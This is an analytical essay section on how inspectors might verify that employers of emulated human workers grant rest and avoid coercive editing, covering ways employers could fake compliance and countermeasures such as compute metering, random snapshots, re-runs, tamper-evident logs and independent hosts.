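The worker's own account cannot settle whether her employer is complying, because the employer may control the hardware she runs on, everything she sees and hears, including clocks, and her memory. She cannot tell from her own experience how fast she is running, how many copies of her exist, or whether she has lost a month.

Nobody has worked out a detailed inspection system for emulated workers. The closest technical research concerns agreements on AI, under which a government would check what companies or other states run in their data centres. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, assumes an opponent that will break a rule only if it can still appear to comply, which also describes an employer who wants cheap labour and a clean record.

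### Five fakes

| Fake | What the inspector finds | What has really happened |
|---|---|---|
| Display copy | A rested worker who describes her evenings off in detail | A thousand other copies of her have had no evenings off |
| Reset before the visit | A worker with nothing to complain about | The employer has removed the weeks she would have complained about |
| Implanted holiday | A worker with fond memories of the coast | She never went |
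| Undeclared copies | Perfect records for everyone on the list | Workers who are not on the list are running elsewhere |
| Work presented as play | Workers absorbed in a puzzle game | Each solved puzzle schedules a delivery for the employer |

Implanting the memory of a holiday requires knowledge of the brain that employers may never have, though copying a rested worker has much the same effect. The other four fakes require only copying, deleting and hiding files, plus a good game designer. To expose the puzzle game, an inspector would have to find out where the solutions go, because plenty of people enjoy their work and asking the players whether they enjoy the game would not settle the matter.

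Simulated surroundings also make interviews less reliable. Hanson expects workers to suspect that any unusual event may be a simulated loyalty test. If they do, a labour inspector's visit will look like one, and a worker who has not had a free hour in months may tell the inspector that everything is fine.

The employer can also rehearse the inspection. Suppose it stages a fake one for 1,000 overworked copies, and 200 of them complain. It deletes those 200, resets the other 800 to the moment before the fake inspector arrived, and lets the real one in. The real inspector then meets only copies that kept quiet in the rehearsal, even though they have no false beliefs or altered desires.

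An employer could use the same tricks on an emulated inspector who runs on its machines. It could show her a simulated office, or restart her until she approves of what she sees.

### Do the hours add up?

Running a mind takes hardware and energy, which an outsider can measure without asking anyone inside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of AI data centres into verifying that declared uses comply with the rules and verifying that there are no undeclared uses. In one method it describes, inspectors use power meters and other sensors outside the chips to estimate how much computing took place, then check that the declared work accounts for all of it.

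Suppose a site can run 1,000,000 subjective hours a day and the employer declares 900,000. If the capacity figure is right, hidden workers there can live at most 100,000 subjective hours a day. That still leaves room for four workers running around the clock at 1,000 times human speed, or more than 4,000 at human speed. Over a clock year, hidden workers could live through more than 4,000 unrecorded subjective years. Meters showing that the spare machines were idle would tighten the limit.

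An error in the capacity figure changes the possible hidden total by the same amount. If the site can really run 1,100,000 hours, that total doubles to 200,000. Electricity use could also mislead an inspector. Hanson expects some emulations to run on reversible hardware, which wastes very little energy and typically loses less per operation the more slowly it runs. In the simplest case, twice as many machines at half the speed do the same work on half the electricity, so an inspector who read the meter without also counting the machines would miss half the hours.

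Even if inspectors knew the exact total of hours run, they couldn't tell from it how many were work and how many were rest. Under a rule of one hour off for every two worked, the 900,000 declared hours should consist of 600,000 hours of work and 300,000 hours off. If the employer has everyone work all 900,000, the meters read the same, and the employer gets 50% more work from the same hardware. Shavit describes a similar problem with AI, where training a model for public benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and the two differ at most in code and data.

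Sales records might help, because they come partly from the employer's customers. If a translation agency declares 600,000 hours of work a day but sells an amount of translation that usually takes 850,000, the discrepancy would justify a closer look. It wouldn't justify a fine, because the agency might have unusually good translators.

The AI research also addresses an easier problem. Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Shavit accepts that older and consumer chips will escape monitoring, so violations below a certain size will go unnoticed. That may be tolerable if only huge training runs are dangerous, but an employer can mistreat a single worker on any hardware that can run one mind. At the site above, an accounting error of 0.1% would leave 1,000 subjective hours a day unaccounted for, enough to run about 40 workers at human speed without rest.

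### What 300 random snapshots can show

An inspector has to examine the workers themselves to find out how they spent their hours. Shavit proposes that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of their memory, so that inspectors can later examine a random sample of chips. A snapshot of an emulated worker would capture her mind at a moment that neither she nor her employer had chosen, and the inspector could restart it on independent hardware and talk to her. Showing the inspector a display copy or resetting a worker shortly before a visit would do little to defeat this check, because the employer does not know when the snapshot will be taken.

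Suppose the employer mistreats 1% of its copies and the inspector draws 300 at random. The chance that he finds at least one mistreated copy is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

The result hardly depends on the size of the workforce. Three hundred samples are as good for a million workers as for ten thousand.

Sampling works only under two conditions. First, the inspector has to draw the sample from all copies, including those the employer has not declared. If the mistreated 1% run on a machine he does not know about, he will not find them however many samples he takes. Second, the test has to recognise mistreatment. If it does so only half the time, his chance of finding a case in 300 samples falls from 95% to 78%. A test that wrongly flags one well-treated worker in a hundred would also produce about three false alarms in 300 samples, so a single alarm would not be enough to convict an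 employer.

Rare abuse takes far more samples to detect. If the employer mistreats one copy in a thousand, an inspector who samples 300 copies has only a 26% chance of finding a case, and would need to sample about 3,000 to reach 95%.

The inspector should check random machines at random times rather than pick workers from a list, because a fast copy made for a single shift will be gone before an official picks her name. If each snapshot captures whatever the machine is running at that moment, the chance of catching mistreatment depends on how much of the computing it takes up, so the employer gains nothing by deleting copies quickly.

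A snapshot can still mislead an inspector. If an employer resets its workers every evening, none of them will remember more than one day of overwork, so each will describe a single long day when interviewed. To detect the resets, the inspector would have to notice that they all describe the same day.

### Running an hour again

Two snapshots of the same worker allow a stronger test, similar to one for checking AI training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how an AI company could give the complete record of a training run to a data centre that both sides trust. The data centre would repeat parts of the run and check that they end where the company says they did.

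For an emulated worker, the test might work as follows:

1. The hardware saves her state at two moments an hour apart.
2. The employer keeps a record of everything that reached her senses in between, along with any random numbers the emulation used.
3. An independent data centre starts from the first state and feeds in the recorded hour.
4. It compares the result with the second state.

If they match, the recorded hour is enough to explain how she got from one state to the other. They would normally not match if someone had edited or reset her in between, or if she had really spent the hour doing accounts while the record shows her walking on a beach.

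The test raises a moral problem because somebody lives through the hour again. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. An inspector who repeated an hour of torture to prove that it had happened would therefore be torturing someone. He can avoid this by reading the record first. If it shows abuse, he has his evidence without running anything. If it shows a pleasant hour, repeating the recorded hour does no harm, even if the record is false and the original hour was dreadful. If the two final states match, ending the repeated copy loses no memories, because the second snapshot already contains an identical mind.

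Matching works only if the computation gives the same result each time. Baker and colleagues list uncontrolled variation between runs as a practical problem in checking AI systems. In a model of a brain, a tiny rounding difference might grow until two runs without tampering produced visibly different thoughts. Inspectors would then have to decide how large a mismatch to accept, and a subtle edit might fall within that limit.

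The employer could also keep one worker who really spends her time on the beach and submit her record repeatedly. An inspector could guard against this by demanding a record for every hour of every machine. Shavit takes this approach with AI, where a company shows that it did not carry out a forbidden training run partly by showing what its chips were doing instead. An employer that declared 900,000 hours would have to keep records of them all, and the data centre would rerun a random few. Rerunning one hour in a thousand would add about 0.1% to running costs, plus the cost of storage.

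### Logs and copying histories

All of these checks rely on records that the employer cannot secretly rewrite. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it, so changing one entry changes every later fingerprint. If the employer sends the latest fingerprint to an outside body every few minutes, it cannot alter last month's hours without the outside body noticing.

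An inspector can use such a log to confirm that nobody has changed an entry since the employer made it, but not that the entry was true or that the employer recorded everything that happened. If an employer records eight hours for a worker who did twenty, the inspector will find the false entry unaltered.

The most useful log for emulated workers might be a history of copying. Hanson expects them to want reliable records of their origins and to save audio and video recordings of their lives. If every act of copying, resetting and deletion were logged, an inspector could trace any worker's sibling copies. A log showing that an employer made 1,000 copies, held an event labeled "training", and deleted 200 of the copies that afternoon would reveal the rehearsed inspection. It would also show repeated selection for willingness to work, which leaves no trace in the mind of the worker selected.

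But an undeclared copy has no entry. Chips that could prove what software they are running would help close this gap, although Baker and colleagues warn that such features still have severe security problems and that a determined state could probably get around them for now.

### Time off on someone else's computer

A law could require leisure to take place on an independent host, perhaps one operated by a union or a public agency, instead of having inspectors check it on the employer's hardware. At the end of a shift, the employer would send the worker's state to the host, which would run her for four subjective hours and send her back. An hour costs about the same on either machine, so the main extra costs would be the transfer and the host's administration.

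The host knows from its own machines that the worker was conscious and for how long. It can offer her company, a choice of things to do and a private conversation with an adviser. If it releases only her final state to the employer, disguising work as puzzles becomes pointless, because the employer never receives the solutions. The host can also compare her state on arrival with her state when she last left, and ask for records of the time in between.

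An employer can get around this by sending a copy on leave and keeping the original at work. When the rested copy returns, the employer deletes her or puts her to work as well. The host did give the copy four hours off, and its records are accurate, but the original got no rest. Hosting therefore works only if the employer cannot use any version of the worker it keeps while she is away.

In *Secure homes for digital people*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes how cryptography might protect a digital person from whoever owns the hardware she runs on. He would encrypt her code, together with a small virtual "home" that she controls, so that a computer could run the program without revealing or changing what is inside. The hardware's owner could supply messages and electricity, but could not read her thoughts, edit her desires or decide what she saw. She could withdraw to her home whenever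 she liked and check there that a message from an inspector carried a genuine signature.

This would not stop the owner from saving the encrypted program and running it twice. The owner could try a billion different messages on the same saved state and keep the version of her that gave the desired answer. Christiano's remedy is a small trusted device with a counter. It signs each message together with the next number, and her program advances only if both the signature and the number are correct. A restored old state would need a number that the device has already used and will not sign again. She could allow a copy by accepting a second device. A trusted outsider could do the device's job, but each new message would then need a round trip. At 1,000 times human speed, a round trip of a tenth of a second lasts 100 subjective seconds.

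The larger obstacle is how much the encryption slows computation. Christiano estimates that today's strongest method slows it by a factor of roughly ten billion, so an eight-hour shift at human speed would take about nine million years. He can imagine improvements reducing the factor to two, but thinks it might stay at ten or ten thousand, and he expects that most digital people will never have this protection. Even a factor of two would double the cost of every hour of work. For a worker who would otherwise never stop, that is as expensive as requiring twelve hours off in every 24, but the worker would get no time off.

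It also gives her no power to make anyone run her. An employer who dislikes how often she goes home can leave her paused. If someone stole an unprotected copy of her before she moved into her secure home, the encryption doesn't protect that copy.

Encryption also makes inspection harder, because it would hide both a secure home and a criminal's sweatshop. Bostrom and Shulman note that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide. A law might allow encrypted minds only if the person inside holds the keys and regularly tells an outsider that she is well. Someone would still have to check that her employer had not given her the keys and shaped her opinion of them.

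### Inspectors who forget

Some checks require a mind to examine the worker's mind. To judge whether a worker was free during her evening, an inspector may have to know what she feared would happen if she said no. He would also learn the employer's trade secrets and a good deal about her marriage. Three proposals aim to release the inspector's judgement while keeping the other information private.

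Hanson suggests using short-lived copies of police officers, who study private information and report only the legal violations they find. For disputes between two parties, he describes a "safe" where a short-lived copy from each side can talk freely with all the evidence available. The safe then outputs a single yes or no. An employer could send in a manager who knows everything about the firm, and a regulator could send an inspector. The public would learn only whether the inspector was satisfied.

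Bostrom and Shulman have a similar idea, in which a digital inspector with full access discards its memories after reporting whether it found criminal activity. They add that its source code could be open, so everyone could check how it works.

Shulman proposed the most elaborate version in 2010, for treaties between countries that do not trust each other. Each country would contribute copies from its own ruling lineage to a joint team. An open-source program would protect the team from tampering, and all members would inspect what came in through its sensors. Each member could raise the alarm independently. Their messages would be public and too short to hide a code. The team would regularly return to saved states, so a country could admit the inspectors without fearing that they would remember its weak points. For labour rules, the employer, a union and the regulator could each supply members.

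A joint team makes bribery harder, because an employer would have to bribe every member to suppress an alarm. A one-bit report protects secrets. Neither guarantees that the inspectors saw the whole firm. The team can confirm that nobody has tampered with its sensors, but those sensors could still be accurately recording a simulation. One side could also have planted a flaw in the program itself. Bostrom and Shulman raise this danger for jointly built treaty enforcers in general, and suggest that the less skilled side could write the program and the more skilled side inspect it.

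Whoever runs the safe has the same power over the inspector that an employer has over a worker. An employer that ran the safe could restart the inspector with different selections of documents until the inspector answered yes. The safe would therefore have to run on hardware that neither side controlled alone.

Forgetting also makes for worse inspectors. Hanson objected to Shulman on Overcoming Bias that an organisation built from brief copies of one mind would innovate much less, because what the copies learn on different tasks is hard to merge. A team that returns to the same saved state after every visit will fall for the same trick every time. The agency could retrain the original on known frauds and save a new state, but the more its inspectors are allowed to report about how a fraud worked, the more secrets they carry out.

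Inspectors of this kind are also short-lived working copies. If the law gives every running copy four hours off for eight hours of work, the inspector must get her time off before she ends. She would have to spend it somewhere sealed, because she would still remember everything she saw.

A one-bit answer is also a poor basis for punishment. An employer told only that it broke the rules cannot defend itself, and a court cannot review the reasoning. A violation result would make more sense as grounds for a full inspection, in which both sides see the evidence.

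### What an honest employer could prove

Cooperating with an inspector doesn't show that an employer follows the rules, because a careful cheat would cooperate in the same way as an employer that gives all its workers their time off and has never edited any of them. Both would let the inspector in, show their logs and allow interviews with any worker.

Passing an inspection is good evidence of compliance only if cheats rarely pass. Suppose one employer in ten cheats, and honest employers always pass. If cheats also pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the probability that an employer is cheating only from 10% to about 9%. If cheats pass 5% of the time, a pass lowers that probability to about 0.6%. Honest employers therefore benefit from checks that are hard to pass dishonestly, even if the checks are a nuisance. They also benefit commercially, because the checks expose cheating rivals with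 cheaper labour. Shavit makes a similar point about states, citing Russia's acceptance of random American inspections of its missiles in return for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

An employer cannot directly prove that it has no hidden workers, but it can account for every machine it owns. The law could require this and make unexplained machine time an offence, whether or not anyone suffered during it. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspection works somewhat like this, since a state's refusal to cooperate can count against it. Employers would then know what they had to prove, and regulators could act without first finding a victim. The rule would still miss machines that an employer owned secretly. Shavit proposes tracking each AI chip from the factory so that a company could not understate how many it has. That might work for emulations too if they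 needed specialised chips from a few factories, but not if they could run on any hardware.

An honest employer may find it easiest to prove compliance by letting a separate company own the hardware, which would take away the employer's power to cheat. Inspectors would then watch one host instead of a thousand employers.

Employers have good reason to fear snapshots and re-runs, because every snapshot that leaves the building is a complete skilled worker whom a thief could put to work. Workers may object to the snapshots even more than employers do, since Hanson expects most emulations to fear such mind theft as a route to slavery and torture. Bostrom and Shulman compare the piracy of digital minds to kidnapping. An agency that stored 300 snapshots from every firm in the country would be a prime target for thieves, so it should examine them quickly in a sealed facility without archiving them.

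### The privacy of the people inspected

Bradley and Saad count surveillance among the wrongs that a company does to its emulation, Emma, in their story. The company monitors her thoughts constantly, usually without her knowledge, and engineering her consent would not excuse this. A labour inspector who reads a worker's memories also intrudes on her privacy, even though he means well.

Making inspection voluntary would not solve this. Employers would prefer workers who refused, and an inspector could not tell from a refusal whether the worker had something to report. Mandatory inspection would intrude on every worker, though most had done nothing to deserve it.

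Sampling intrudes on few workers when the workforce is large. The 900,000 declared hours in the earlier example equal 37,500 people running at human speed all day, and 300 snapshots would leave more than 99% of them alone. At 1,000 times human speed, the same hours need fewer than 40 workers at a time. If the same workers stayed all day, each would appear in about eight snapshots, spread over two and a half years of her life.

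Some checks intrude much less than others. Meters reveal nothing about anyone's thoughts. An independent host needs to report only that a worker was there for four hours, and can keep her activities private. Re-runs expose everything she saw and heard in the chosen hour, and a search for altered desires may require reading her mind more closely than any employer would. A code could have inspectors start with the least intrusive checks and allow the others only when the figures are inconsistent, much as police need a reason to search a house.

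Researchers disagree about how far inspectors may go. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house a digital mind, including private computers, because otherwise someone could secretly imprison, copy or kill a person there. They think something like child protection services may be necessary. Shavit, writing about AI models, rejects policing what individuals do on their own computers as ethically unacceptable. The two positions conflict only if a digital mind can run on a home computer. Society would then have to either search people's computers or accept that some will hold imprisoned minds.

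The power to inspect could also be dangerous. Shulman points out that copied police could provide one observer for every resident, which a government could use to uphold a liberal constitution or to make a tyranny permanent. Baker and colleagues have the same worry about checks on AI, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A full-time inspector for each worker would also double the cost of every hour the worker ran, and the same money would buy each worker an hour off for every hour worked.

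### Which rule is easiest to check?

Limits on speed are easy to check. Suppose the hardware takes two snapshots of a worker, each timestamped by an outside clock. The inspector can rerun the period between them to measure how much subjective time she lived through, then divide that by the clock time to get her speed. The inspector doesn't need to know whether she was working or happy, or what she wanted. A limit on continuous running is nearly as easy to check, but pausing the worker would satisfy it, even though she would experience no rest. To check a limit on continuous work, the inspector has to know what she did during her breaks.

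For *required off-duty time*, inspectors could verify the total hours fairly well on the employer's own machines, but they could verify the share of real leisure only by sampling and re-running parts of the off-duty period. If an independent host ran the worker during that time, they could verify the leisure directly, provided the employer could not keep a spare copy of her at work. It is harder to establish whether she felt free, because a worker who spends her evening at the host rehearsing tomorrow's presentation may love her job or be afraid of losing it.

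*Bans on coercive editing* are hard to verify. A re-run can reveal a direct edit made between two recorded states, but not one made before the records began. It also won't expose a change that the employer caused through ordinary experience, such as a year of punishments for mentioning holidays, because the re-run will reproduce that change. An inspector who watched the whole year would see what had happened, but a sample of single hours might show only a few unpleasant meetings. Even when the inspector can see an edit, somebody has to judge whether the worker consented freely, and hardware measurements can't settle that.

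This order is unfortunate, because an employer who can edit workers can get around the other two rules. Regulators could respond by checking whether the employer had the means to change a worker's desires this month. An inspector can investigate that without examining her mind, by finding out who held the keys, who owned the hardware and what the host's log contains. Establishing whether the employer has ever changed her desires would require looking into her whole history.
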